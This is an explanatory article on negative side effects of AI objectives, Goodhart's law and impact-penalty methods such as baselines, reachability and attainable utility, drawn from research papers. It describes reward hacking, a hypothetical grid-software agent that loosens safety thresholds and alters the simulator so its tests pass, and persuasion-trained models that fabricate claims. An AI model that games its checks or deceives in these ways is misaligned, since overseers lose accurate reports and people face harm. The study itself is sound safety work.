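# Negative side effects of AI objectives, impact penalties and proportionality

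## What is a negative side effect of an AI objective?

An AI system that acts usually works towards an objective, which is a rule for scoring outcomes. Its designers build or train it to maximise that score. The rule covers only what the designers thought to include, so it leaves out much of the world. A negative side effect is a harmful change that the task did not require and the objective did not count. For example, a program might delete a user's files while removing a computer virus. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), which first set out the problem for machine learning, gives the example of a robot that knocks over a vase while moving a box across a room. Most of the work since then, along with its vocabulary, comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from the scores its actions earn.

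### Agents and objectives

*Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) describes a household robot whose owner, Alice, asks it to go to a purple door. She forgets to add that it should not break the vase on the way.

The robot is the agent, and the house around it is the environment. A state is a description of the robot and the house at one moment, including where the robot is and whether the vase is whole. An action is something the robot can do in that state, such as stepping left. The robot's policy is the rule for choosing an action in each state. The objective is a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each state. Suppose the reward is 1 when the robot reaches the purple door and 0 otherwise.

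What counts is the total over a whole run, which reinforcement learning calls the return. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, an overview of the field, gives it as a discounted sum:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

G is the return, and r₀, r₁ and r₂ are the rewards at the first three time steps. The dots continue the pattern to the end of the run. The discount factor, γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The best policy is the one with the highest expected return, which is the return averaged over the possible outcomes of chance events.

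With Murphy's γ of 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.99¹⁵, or 0.86, if it arrives after 15 steps, and 0.84 if it arrives after 17. Suppose the straight path to the door takes 15 steps and runs through the vase, while the way round takes 17. The straight path is then worth about 0.02 more, so the best policy for Alice's objective is to walk through the vase and break it. The vase's price doesn't affect this result, because no term in the sum refers to the vase.

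Researchers often call such an agent "indifferent" to whatever the objective leaves out, meaning that the objective gives the same score to two outcomes that differ only in an omitted attribute. Amodei and colleagues point out that in a large environment an agent might cause major disruption for even a tiny advantage in the task.

### The vase and the omelette

Many useful tasks require breaking things, so damage alone cannot define a side effect. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with two examples. In one, an agent must get from point A to point B as quickly as possible, and a vase stands in the shortest path. In the other, the agent must make an omelette, which requires breaking some eggs. Both agents would by default do something irreversible. Breaking the eggs is part of the task, but breaking the vase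 is a side effect because the agent could go around it and still reach point B, only slightly later.

This rules out a flat ban on irreversible changes, which might seem the simplest safeguard. Krakovna and colleagues note that an agent forbidden to make its starting state unreachable could not make the omelette, however high the reward. They prefer to subtract an impact penalty from the reward, large enough to outweigh the benefit of saving a couple of steps but not the reward for making a meal.

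Some effects are both unavoidable and unwelcome, and the two examples don't show how to classify them. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) defines negative side effects as undesired effects that occur in addition to the intended ones, and treats avoidability as just one property on which they differ. A self-driving car that speeds through puddles and soaks pedestrians has caused a negative side effect even if every road to the destination has puddles. Side effects also differ in whether they can be reversed. A mark that a robot leaves on a wall can be painted over, though the robot may need somebody else to do the painting.

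Their taxonomy also classifies side effects by whether they stop the agent from finishing its task. Often they do not, and such effects are typically harder to identify at design time because the task score does not reflect them. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner in Florida ran over animal faeces and continued its cleaning cycle, smearing the mess around the house.

Side effects can also be harmless or even welcome, and Amodei and colleagues say there is no need to avoid one that everybody likes. They expect side effects to be harmful on average because people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves, so an arbitrary change is more likely to make things worse than better.

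### Task reward and environment reward

*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) splits the reward a designer intends into two components. The task reward concerns the job, which for Alice's robot is reaching the purple door. The environment reward concerns how the agent should behave in the house whatever its job, including how it treats the vase.

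Designers tend to get the task reward roughly right, because the task is the reason they are building the agent. The environment reward is much easier to get wrong, since it has to cover everything people would mind happening outside the task. A designer who thinks of the vase beforehand can attach a negative reward to breaking it. But there may be many different kinds of "vase", as Amodei and colleagues put it, and the robot might also short out an electrical socket or damage the walls. Shah and colleagues add that people forget to mention such preferences because they are already satisfied, as when the vases in a room are all unbroken.

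Designers nevertheless usually write the list by hand. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) says that designers currently use constraints or negative rewards to specify, case by case, what an agent should not do, and that this is unlikely to scale to more complex environments. Such lists are usually incomplete, and a more capable agent will be better at finding the gaps.

Several of these papers liken the difficulty to the frame problem, which John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969, when much of AI research represented the world in logical formulae. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* illustrates it with the rules that painting an object changes its colour and moving an object changes its position. If someone paints a red object blue inside the house and then moves it to the garden, we would expect it to still be blue. But the two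 rules establish only that it is in the garden, because neither rules out that moving an object also changes its colour. To rule this out, the programmer must write a "frame axiom" for each property that each action leaves unchanged. With M actions and N properties, that makes almost M × N axioms, so 100 actions and 1,000 properties would need close to 100,000.

Logicians have more or less solved this technical problem by formalising a default, the "common sense law of inertia", on which an action leaves a property unchanged unless there is evidence to the contrary. Alice needs a different default, about what *ought* to stay the same, because the logicians' default only predicts what will. A robot with flawless predictions would foresee the broken vase and still have no term in its objective that counted the vase. Lindner and colleagues regard a penalty on large changes to the world as a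 coarse approximation of the default Alice needs.

Even a default such as "leave everything else alone" depends on what counts as a change. The philosopher Jerry Fodor invented a property to illustrate this. A particle is a "fridgeon" whenever Fodor's fridge is switched on, so flicking the switch changes this property for an astronomical number of particles. Nobody would want a robot to avoid fridges for that reason, so someone has to choose which properties matter before the default has a definite meaning.

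The same gap appears in current software agents. Abrich (2026), in *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers*, examined the programs that check whether a language-model agent has completed a task correctly. Software engineers divide such a check into a postcondition (the requested change happened) and a frame condition (nothing else changed). In one task from AppWorld, a set of simulated everyday apps, the agent must use a payment app to send one request to each of three colleagues who still owe money for a dinner. Abrich repeated the last request, so one colleague received it twice. The checker still passed the run, because it matched each new request to an expected share by its receiver and never counted the requests. Three published training methods whose rewards come from these checks would give the run with the duplicate full reward.

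In AppWorld, the checkers rejected all 168 runs in which Abrich had left work out or entered a wrong value, but passed six runs with a confirmed extra change. Abrich designed the edits after reading the checkers' code, so the contrast partly reflects where Abrich looked for gaps. Once someone had thought of counting the new records, the repair took one added line per task type.

### Four things that are not side effects of the objective

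Lindner and colleagues offer a useful test, which is to ask whether a harm would still occur if an oracle supplied the best possible policy for the objective exactly as the designer wrote it. If it would, the harm is a side effect of the objective. Otherwise, it has some other cause.

Accidents during learning are not negative side effects by this test. An agent that learns by trial and error has to try different actions, some of which are dangerous. Amodei and colleagues imagine an office-cleaning robot that experiments with ways of mopping and puts a wet mop in an electrical outlet. The robot's objective may be sound, and it would not do this once it had finished learning. Research on this problem is called safe exploration.

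Harm from plain incompetence also falls outside the narrower definition. In South Korea, a robot vacuum cleaner mistook the hair of a woman asleep on the floor for dust and locked onto it. Saisubramanian and colleagues count this as a negative side effect because their definition includes harm from an agent's incomplete knowledge. On the narrower definition, it looks more like an error of perception, for which better sensors would be the natural remedy. Better sensors would not protect Alice's vase, and greater skill may even put it at more risk, because a more skilful robot finds the short path more reliably.

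Reward hacking is harder to separate from negative side effects, because the oracle does not eliminate it. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) defines it as discovering an effective but unintended way to obtain reward. For example, a cleaning robot that earns reward for seeing no mess might close its eyes. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) cites a real instance, in which designers rewarded progress in a race and the agent collected checkpoint rewards instead of completing the course. An agent that hacks its reward scores well without doing what the designers intended, whereas an agent that causes a side effect may do what they intended but damage something else in the process.

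The two can occur together. If designers reward a robot for using up cleaning supplies, assuming that more bleach means more cleaning, it may pour the bleach down the drain, which wastes the bleach and leaves the office dirty. Usage also varies. Lindner and colleagues include agents that exploit flaws in a video game among their examples of side effects.

Negative side effects arise from innocent requests, unlike deliberate misuse, where a person asks for the harm. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) gave 11 language models ordinary office tasks with email, calendars and support tickets. In 15.2% of 2,211 runs, the model made a change that the user had not authorised.

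### The first proposals

Amodei and colleagues credited earlier, informal discussion of "low impact agents", and contributed by treating side effects as a research problem in machine learning, one of five they listed under accidents. They conceded that the designer of each task could deal with its side effects separately. But knocking over furniture is probably bad whether a robot is painting or cleaning, so a solution for one task might transfer to others.

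"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" proposed penalising change to the environment, using a formula that designers write or one that the system learns over many tasks. It also proposed penalising an agent for gaining the means to cause large effects, as when a robot carries a bucket of water into a room full of electronics. Its other suggestions were to have agents consider the interests of the people around them, and to leave an agent uncertain about its true reward, with a starting assumption that random changes are more likely to be bad than good.

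Some harm is often unavoidable, so a system also needs a rule of proportionality, which sets how much harm is acceptable for the sake of the task.

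## When does an objective that ignores people harm them?

An objective can leave people out without harming them. A chess program's objective has no term for anyone's health, but playing better chess doesn't make anyone ill. Harm requires a link between what the objective rewards and what it omits. The link theorists have studied most closely is a shared resource, such as water or attention. An agent can then raise its score by moving the resource from the omitted attribute to the rewarded one. It will keep doing so as long as its score rises, even after the change starts to do more harm than good.

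### A reservoir with two users

Suppose a reservoir holds 10 units of water. A farm gets x units and a town gets y, so x + y = 10. The true value of a split, counting everyone, is

V = ln x + ln y

The natural logarithm, ln, rises steeply at first and then flattens, so an extra unit matters less to someone who already has plenty. As y approaches zero, ln y falls without limit, which makes it a suitable way to model a town running out of drinking water. The designers of a water-control agent reward it for x alone.

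| Farm's water, x (the agent's score) | Town's water, y | True value, V |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 2.77 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.22 |
| 8 | 2 | 2.77 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | −0.01 |
| 9.999 | 0.001 | −4.61 |

The agent starts at x = 2. While it moves the first three units, the score and the true value rise together, because water is worth more to the dry farm than to the well-supplied town. Anyone who tested the agent at this stage would conclude that the objective worked. Past x = 5, the true value falls while the score keeps rising. By x = 8 the whole benefit is gone, but the agent continues because moving more water still raises the score.

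The starting point affects when harm begins. If the farm and the town had already agreed on an even split, the agent would do harm from the first drop. V also adds everyone's gains and losses together, which hides how they are distributed. The town loses water from the beginning, even while V is rising.

### Goodhart's law

The split between score and value after x = 5 is an example of Goodhart's law. Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities in monetary policy tended to collapse once policymakers used them for control. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) recounts that Marilyn Strathern later gave the law its familiar, more general form, that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure.

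*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that whether Goodhart's law holds depends on the gap between the measure and the true goal, particularly on how often that gap is extremely large. If extremely large gaps are very rare, the options with the highest scores are still good ones. If they are common enough, the highest scores come mostly from errors in the measure, and further optimisation is either useless (the weak form of the law) or harmful (the strong form).

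Some of this work assumed that the error has nothing to do with the goal. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) finds that without that assumption, optimisation can become harmful rather than just useless. The assumption fails in the reservoir example because the farm's extra water comes out of the town's supply, so the score is most misleading when the town is worst off. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) cautions that these mechanisms do not make every proxy harmful, and that the effect depends on the measure, the available choices and the environment.

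Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) measured the pattern in language models. They optimised against a reward model, a neural network that predicts how people would judge a model's answers. According to the summary in *The Veto Variable* (2026), the score from this proxy kept rising while true performance peaked and then declined. A second reward model stood in for human judges and produced the "true" scores, so the experiment does not directly measure how far the proxy departed from what people wanted.

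### When the loss has no limit

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) worked out the general case in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, a person cares about L attributes of the world and always prefers more of each, but a resource constraint prevents them from all rising together indefinitely. The person can include only J attributes in a robot's objective, where J is less than L. The robot then changes the world step by step until its score can go no higher. The model assumes nothing else about the robot's methods.

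Their first theorem is that if the world settles into a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly, use the freed resource to raise a rewarded attribute, and get a higher score, so the world would not yet have settled.

The lowest possible value need not be disastrous. If a separate pipe guaranteed the town 3 units, the agent would have to stop at x = 7, where V is 3.04, still above its starting level. With a guarantee of only 1 unit, V would end at 2.20. The second theorem gives two conditions under which the loss can exceed any limit. At least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough, and a large enough change to the world in any direction must be either impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns like those in the reservoir satisfy the second condition, given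 a few technical assumptions. When both conditions hold, the loss occurs whichever attributes the designer rewards and however the robot optimises.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a system that ranks online content. The designers value advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being equally, but reward only the first two. The squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100. Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 each, and diversity and well-being at 7 each, for a total of 16. Optimisation can first raise the total to 20, with all four at 5, but it ends with revenue and engagement at about 7.07 and the other two at zero, for a total of 14.1. The loss occurred whichever two attributes the designers rewarded.

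Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that optimisation is safe if the robot keeps every omitted attribute unchanged. With a suitable proxy, each gain in score is then an equal gain in true value. This is the theoretical case for impact penalties, which discourage departures from some baseline. But the result doesn't guarantee any gains. Holding the town at 8 units also holds the farm at 2, although the best split would move 3 units from the town to the farm. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell add that making a robot preserve a large and unknown set of attributes is hard in practice.

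The other remedy is to keep changing the objective. At regular intervals the person looks at the world and rewards whichever attributes would now benefit most from extra resources. At x = 2, a little more water adds value four times as fast on the farm as in the town, so the person rewards the farm's supply. At x = 5 the two rates are equal, so the person switches the robot off. This works only if the robot changes the world slowly enough for people to react, does not interfere with their corrections, and does not waste resources. A robot that might destroy most of the town's water to give the farm one more drop would be safe only if the person switched it off immediately.

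Both theorems concern objectives that ignore an attribute completely. Neth (2026) argued that researchers should also study proxies that respond to every attribute but simplify how people value them. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) report this objection in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* and find that such proxies can be catastrophic too.

In one example, an agent controls two switches at a railway junction. People give a value of 0.9 to sending both trains straight on, 0.7 or 0.4 to diverting just one of them, and 0 to diverting both, which causes a crash. An agent could disagree with people only about the crash, valuing it at 1.0, and therefore choose it. A test based on the rate of disagreement can thus miss a disastrous error, though the example does not show that training is likely to produce one.

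### How much information does a safe objective need?

The obvious response to the danger of leaving things out of an objective is to include more. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) estimates how much more is needed. It studies "consequentialist" objectives, which score outcomes and ignore how the agent brought them about. These objectives are attractive because a designer can reward an agent for curing cancer without knowing how to do it.

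One definition counts a result as catastrophic if it falls below a safety threshold somewhere between two reference values. The "contemporary value" is the best expected result of acting with no information about the environment or people's preferences. For example, a humanoid robot running an untrained neural network would probably fall over and leave the world much as it was. The "primordial value" is the best expected result of competently pursuing an objective unrelated to people's preferences. For example, a superintelligent robot with a random objective might rearrange the world beyond recognition.

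*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) later refined the reference points. The upper one became the value of deploying no agent, and the lower one became the value of a course of events unrelated to human preferences. By this standard, a catastrophic agent undoes much of what human activity has achieved. A robot that knocks over a vase does worse than no robot but causes no catastrophe.

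A March paper describes a coding agent that maintains the software for an energy grid. The utility company rewards it for having few outages and for passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds. It then modifies the simulator so that the code still passes. The agent now scores very well on both measures, but the grid is at risk of a catastrophic blackout. An incompetent agent would pose little danger, because it would be unlikely to write a change that the company would accept.

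The main theorem gives a minimum for the information that a safe objective must carry:

I ≥ D / p

I is the number of bits that the objective contains about people's true preferences. D grows as safe outcomes become rarer, and is roughly proportional to the number of bits needed to pick out one of them. The variable p is the probability that a capable agent could bring about the easiest outcome to attain if it tried. Dividing by p matters because the safe outcome that the designer picks may be unattainable, and the objective then has to identify about 1/p fallbacks.

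For the coding agent, an outcome is a complete record of future prompts, data and logs. Marklund and colleagues suggest that specifying one might take terabytes, and that a contingency plan might need millions or billions of them, which is more than any designer could supply.

The formula can also give small answers. Suppose the safety threshold is 0.5 on a scale with a maximum of 1, an unrelated objective achieves 0.001 (with an allowance for chance variation), and p is one in a million. D is then about 4 bits, and the minimum is about 4 million bits, or half a megabyte. For the minimum to reach a terabyte for a single outcome, the share of outcomes that are safe would need trillions of zeros after the decimal point. That is conceivable if every possible sequence of log entries counts as an outcome, since nearly all of them are gibberish. But a designer could exclude the gibberish with a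 short rule, unless something in the model prevents short rules from working.

### Independent rewards, fixed objectives and perfect optimisers

The independence assumption prevents it. The main theorem assumes that learning that one outcome is good gives no information about whether any other outcome is good. Human preferences have far more structure. For example, someone who wants hospitals to have power wants it in nearly every possible future.

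Marklund and colleagues acknowledge the limitation and offer a second theorem, which sorts outcomes into groups. Outcomes in a group share the same value, but knowing one group's value still doesn't help predict another's. They argue that similar outcomes tend to be attainable or unattainable together, so grouping them barely changes p and the contingency plan remains enormous.

This reply is weaker for broad groups, such as all futures in which the grid keeps running, because a capable agent could attain one of them in almost any circumstances. If p for such a group were one half, the plan would need about two entries instead of a million. But a group that broad would include futures in which something else had gone badly wrong, so its members would not all have the same value. The main question is therefore how much real preferences generalise, and Marklund and colleagues leave a fuller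 treatment of it to future work.

The theorem also assumes that the designer fixes the objective before the agent learns about its environment, but real designers revise their objectives. A utility company that noticed the loosened thresholds could forbid the change, and Marklund and colleagues agree that designers can usually patch any particular failure once they find it. They worry that there are too many possible failures to list in advance, and in a power grid the first sign of one may be the blackout. They suggest that agents should keep learning what people want by taking feedback and asking about outcomes they are unsure of. The theorem does not cover such agents.

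Finally, the theorem assumes an agent that knows its environment and finds the best possible policy for its proxy. Marklund and colleagues prove that a more limited agent, which starts from a harmless default and is penalised for moving away from it, can be useful. They call this result Goldilocks' Law. If some harmless defaults are better than others, then however few bits the designer can supply, some combination of proxy and level of optimisation will beat the contemporary value. In the reservoir, stopping anywhere between x = 2 and x = 8 beats doing nothing.

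The theorem guarantees only that a suitable proxy exists, not that any proxy will do. The proof constructs one by adding random noise to a faint copy of people's true preferences. If a proxy has a systematic error, there may be no safe amount of optimisation, as when the farm and the town already have equal shares. The theorem also doesn't specify when a designer should stop optimising.

Developers already limit optimisation by penalising a language model for drifting too far from its earlier behaviour or by ending training early. Both methods also limit how useful the model can become. Developers usually freeze the model's parameters after training, so the deployed system is not explicitly maximising the objective. Some researchers worry that it may still behave as if it were, and Marklund and colleagues regard the safety of frozen systems as an open question.

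### Models trained on human text and feedback

Language models learn from human writing before they are trained on a particular objective, so they may give some weight to things that the objective omits. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) models this possibility with an agent that divides limited effort among several qualities of its work. The evaluation drives part of the agent's behaviour, and the rest reflects goals absorbed from its designers. Under the paper's assumptions, the agent still puts too little effort into whatever the evaluation does not measure. The shortfall is somewhat smaller when an unmeasured quality tends to improve along with a measured one.

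An objective that gives too little weight to something people care about can still avoid a disaster. Suppose the reservoir agent gives the farm's water its full weight and the town's water half of its true weight. Even a perfect optimiser would then leave the town 3.33 units, and V would be 3.10, which is better than at the start. At a quarter of the true weight, the town would get 2 units and V would return to its starting value of 2.77. At a tenth, V would fall to 2.11. The unlimited losses in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model depend on a weight of exactly zero, but a small weight can still leave people worse off.

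Wang and Huang expect the problem to grow as agents get more tools, because the ways tools can interact multiply faster than developers can check them. Going from ten tools to a hundred raises the number of pairs from 45 to 4,950.

Models also differ in what they absorb from text. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, 2026) found that reward models built on Meta's Llama favoured "agency", while those built on Google's Gemma favoured "communion", two broad dimensions that psychologists use to describe values. The difference remained when the models were trained in the same way on the same human preference data. Reward models evidently contain information about values that did not come from the feedback, but it is not necessarily what the designers wanted.

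Human feedback is a proxy, since people reward answers that seem good to them. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that training on human feedback increased a model's indifference to the truth by about a quarter of the full range of the scale used to measure it. The pressure to mislead people can be stronger when the objective is to win them over. *Moloch's Bargain* (2025) reports that when models competed for sales, votes or social media engagement, small gains in performance came with sharp increases in deception and disinformation.

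In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) followed this process while training two small language models to act as prosecutors in cases from London's historic Old Bailey court, with another model as the juror. The reward depended almost entirely on how far the juror's belief moved towards conviction, so truthfulness was an omitted attribute. Against a sceptical juror, the prosecutors invented about one claim per game at the start of training and more than six after 100 steps.

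Unlike the farm and the town, truth and persuasion do not compete for a fixed resource. Logical argument was associated with larger shifts in the juror's belief, but so were fabrication and coercion, and the reward did not distinguish between them.

Wei and colleagues then tried telling the models which strategies were acceptable, which helped at first but less as training continued. The models' written reasoning showed that they could identify the forbidden strategies, but they used them anyway. Subtracting a penalty from the reward for each forbidden strategy used worked better, and cut the use of those strategies by more than half. Most of the reduction was in coercive tactics, while fabrication and other distortions were harder to remove. However, the penalised models became only about a quarter more persuasive, whereas training for persuasion alone had made the smaller model about three-quarters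 more persuasive. The penalty covered only the 11 kinds of misconduct that the researchers had thought to list.

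## How can an AI system's impact be measured and penalised?

An impact penalty lowers an agent's score when it changes its surroundings, so designers do not have to list everything it should leave intact, such as each vase in a house. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) describes the idea as the "do nothing else" part of an instruction.

Researchers worked out the main methods between 2015 and 2020, mostly with simulated agents on small grids. Recent work on language-model agents still refers to them. For example, *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) traces its question to penalties for making states unreachable.

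### Task reward minus a penalty

Lindner and colleagues give a general form that covers most of the proposals:

total reward = r(s) − λ · d(s, s′)

Here s is the current state and r(s) is the reward the designer specified for it. The baseline, s′, is the state against which the agent's impact is measured. The deviation measure, d, quantifies how far the current state is from the baseline, and the penalty weight, λ, sets the penalty for each unit of deviation.

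For Alice's robot, the straight path through the vase scored about 0.02 more than the way round. Suppose a broken vase counts as a deviation of 0.5, walking about the house counts as none, and λ is 0.1. The penalty for breaking the vase is then about 0.05, even if it applies only once, so the way round scores higher. If the only path ran through the vase, the best policy would be to break it, because the penalty is still far smaller than the reward for reaching the door.

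*Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2017; manuscript dated 2015) proposed a formula of this kind. It added that the task score should have an upper limit that the AI can approach fairly easily, while the penalty should have no upper limit. Otherwise, an AI that makes paperclips could outweigh any penalty by making enough paperclips.

Setting λ is a separate problem. The baseline and the deviation measure are chosen independently, and Krakovna and colleagues showed in the 2019 revision of their paper that each can create its own bad incentives.

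### Choosing a baseline

An obvious baseline is the state of the world when the agent started work. Researchers studying safe exploration had already used it, rewarding a learning agent for remaining able to return to its starting state. This works well if the agent is the only source of change. Otherwise, the agent is also penalised for changes it didn't cause, such as a clock advancing or a person eating food.

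Krakovna and colleagues built a small grid world set in a sushi restaurant. A conveyor belt moves a dish one square after each of the agent's actions, and a hungry customer eats the dish if it reaches the end. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal square, and can get there equally fast whether or not it knocks the dish off the belt. Once the customer has eaten, the agent can no longer reach any state that contains the dish, which raises the penalty. The best policy is therefore to knock the dish off the belt so that the customer can't eat it, a behaviour Krakovna and colleagues call interference.

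The inaction baseline removes that incentive. It is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing since the start. The customer eats in that world too, so the meal adds nothing to the penalty.

Armstrong and Levinstein use a stricter version, in which the AI never came on. To make the comparison meaningful, they imagine that the switch-on signal passes through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. They would also keep the AI in a sealed box so that people can't see whether it is running, since knowing this might change what they do.

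But the inaction baseline has its own problem when the task is to prevent something. In another of Krakovna and colleagues' worlds, a vase on a conveyor belt will break if it reaches the end, and the agent earns 50 points for taking it off. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so an intact vase is a deviation from the baseline, and the agent is penalised for it at every later step. It can avoid further penalties by putting the vase back on the belt after collecting the points. This is called offsetting, because the agent undoes its own effect.

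*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the stepwise inaction baseline, which avoids both problems. This baseline is the state that would have followed if the agent had done nothing instead of taking its last action. The agent is penalised for taking the vase off the belt only once, at the step that also earns the reward. From then on, doing nothing leaves the vase off the belt, so putting it back would not reduce the penalty. The agent also has no reason to touch the sushi, because the customer eats it whether the agent acts or not.

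### Why delayed effects need rollouts

A comparison that restarts at every step can miss delayed harm. Suppose the agent puts a vase on the belt and the vase breaks two steps later. At the moment of the action, the vase is whole in both the actual state and the baseline. By the step when it breaks, the vase is already on the belt, so it would have broken even if the agent had done nothing at that step. The break therefore never appears as a difference between the actual state and the baseline.

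The remedy is an inaction rollout, which simulates what follows if the agent does nothing from now on. The program runs one rollout from the actual state and another from the baseline state, then compares them. The vase breaks only in the rollout that begins with it on the belt, so the agent is penalised when it puts the vase there. Turner and colleagues compare the two rollouts at a single later time step, which misses anything that happens afterwards. Krakovna and colleagues average over all later steps, giving less weight to more distant ones.

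Rollouts need a model that can predict outcomes, and they depend on doing nothing being a sensible default. On a winding road, a self-driving car that does nothing will crash. Krakovna and colleagues note that the agent driving the car would get no penalty for spilling coffee inside it, because the crash would have spilled the coffee anyway.

### When an agent should undo its own effects

The stepwise baseline removes every incentive for offsetting, but some offsetting is desirable. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* describes an agent that must open the front door to leave a house and go to the store. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase inside.

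With the stepwise baseline and rollouts, the agent is penalised when it opens the door, because the vase breaks in the simulated future where the agent then does nothing. The penalty is the same whether or not the agent later closes the door. Once the agent is outside, the door stays open and the vase breaks by default, so leaving the door open adds no penalty. If the baseline is inaction since the start, the agent never opened the door and the vase is whole, so the agent can avoid a penalty by closing the door behind it.

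Closing the door and putting the rescued vase back on the belt are both offsetting, since each undoes something the agent did. Lindner and colleagues distinguish them by the role the effect plays in the task. The agent should close the door, because opening it was only a means of getting to the store, but it should not put the vase back, because saving the vase was the reason for taking it off the belt.

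Neither inaction baseline makes this distinction. "Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks" recommends the baseline of inaction since the start, combined with a task reward that protects the result. In the belt world, the agent would earn reward in every state where the vase is whole, and would lose that reward by putting the vase back on the belt. Lindner and colleagues still considered the problem unsolved in 2021.

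### Comparing features of the world

The deviation measure has to exclude most differences between two states, because any action moves particles around and the differences multiply over time. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore describe the world by a list of coarse features and ignore finer detail. Their examples include the air pressure in Dhaka, the night-time brightness at the South Pole and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. They think constraining a superintelligent AI would take millions or even billions of such features, varied enough that the AI could not gain great power without disturbing some of them.

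One of their formulas for the penalty is

R = max |P(V | X) − P(V | ¬X)|

V is one complete set of values for all the features. X means the AI is on, and ¬X means it is off. R is the largest difference that switching on the AI makes to the probability of any set of values.

The formula compares probabilities because small causes can have large effects that nobody could foresee. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an AI that makes breakfast for a capricious voter, who then changes sides, partly because of the meal, and decides a very close election. The AI could not have predicted this, so the probabilities hardly differ and the impact counts as low.

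Taking the largest difference can understate the AI's impact when there are very many possible sets of values. Suppose the world would have ended up in one of 10,000 equally likely sets, and the AI moves it to one of 10,000 other equally likely sets. The largest difference in probability is only 0.0001, whereas adding up the differences would give 2, the highest possible total. Armstrong and Levinstein allow that "softer" versions of their formula could also work.

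A penalty on all large changes also rules out useful ones, such as deflecting an asteroid. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest dividing that job between two AIs, each of which calculates one coordinate for aiming a laser. Each AI's objective covers only the case in which the other is off. The laser would then miss, so supplying a correct coordinate counts as low impact. When both are on, the laser hits the asteroid. The scheme fails if either AI can observe that the other is running.

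### Counting the states an agent can still reach

Other measures look at what the agent can still do. The simplest, unreachability, asks how hard it would be to get back to the baseline:

d = 1 − reach(s, s′)

The function reach(s, s′) is the expected value of γᴺ under the best policy for getting from s to s′, where γ is the discount factor and N is the number of steps taken. With γ set to 0.99, a baseline five steps away gives a deviation of 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 0.05. With γ set to 1, the number of steps makes no difference, and reach is the probability of ever getting to s′. If the agent cannot reach the baseline, the deviation is at its maximum of 1.

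After one irreversible action, unreachability cannot rise any further. An agent that has broken one vase would pay no more for breaking a hundred. In 2018 Krakovna and colleagues proposed relative reachability to correct this. It considers every state that the agent could have reached from the baseline, and averages the losses:

d = (1/n) Σ max(reach(s′, z) − reach(s, z), 0)

The sum runs over all n states z of the environment. The "max" sets negative differences to zero, so states that have become easier to reach do not cancel out the losses.

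Suppose a room contains three vases that the agent can break but not mend. Each is either whole or broken, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 states. While all three are whole, the agent can reach all eight states, because it can break any combination of vases. After it breaks one, it can reach only the four states in which that vase is broken. The table uses the undamaged room as the baseline and sets γ to 1.

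| Vases broken | States still reachable | Unreachability | Relative reachability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 4/8 = 0.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 6/8 = 0.75 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 7/8 = 0.875 |

Relative reachability does rise with each broken vase, but by half as much each time. The first vase adds 0.5, the second 0.25 and the third 0.125, even if Alice values all three equally. With λ at 0.1, the penalty for breaking the third vase would be about 0.0125, less than the 0.02 the robot gains by taking the straight path. The robot would therefore walk round the first vase but through the last one. It would break the last one even if somebody else had broken the other two, because the penalty depends on how many states are still reachable.

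Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving each state its own weight, since people care about reaching some states much more than others, and learning the weights from human feedback. They acknowledge that the exact calculation is impractical beyond small grids because it covers every pair of states. A room with 30 vases would have more than a billion states. *Can You Undo It?* (2026), which concerns reversibility classes for AI agents' actions, cites relative reachability as earlier work.

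### Attainable utility preservation

Turner and colleagues measure impact by the agent's ability to achieve a set of other goals. The designer supplies the goals as auxiliary reward functions, which need not include what people really want. For each auxiliary goal i, Qᵢ(s, a) is the highest expected return on that goal if the agent takes action a in state s and then pursues the goal as well as possible. Attainable utility preservation (AUP) compares this value with the value of doing nothing for one step, written ∅:

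penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

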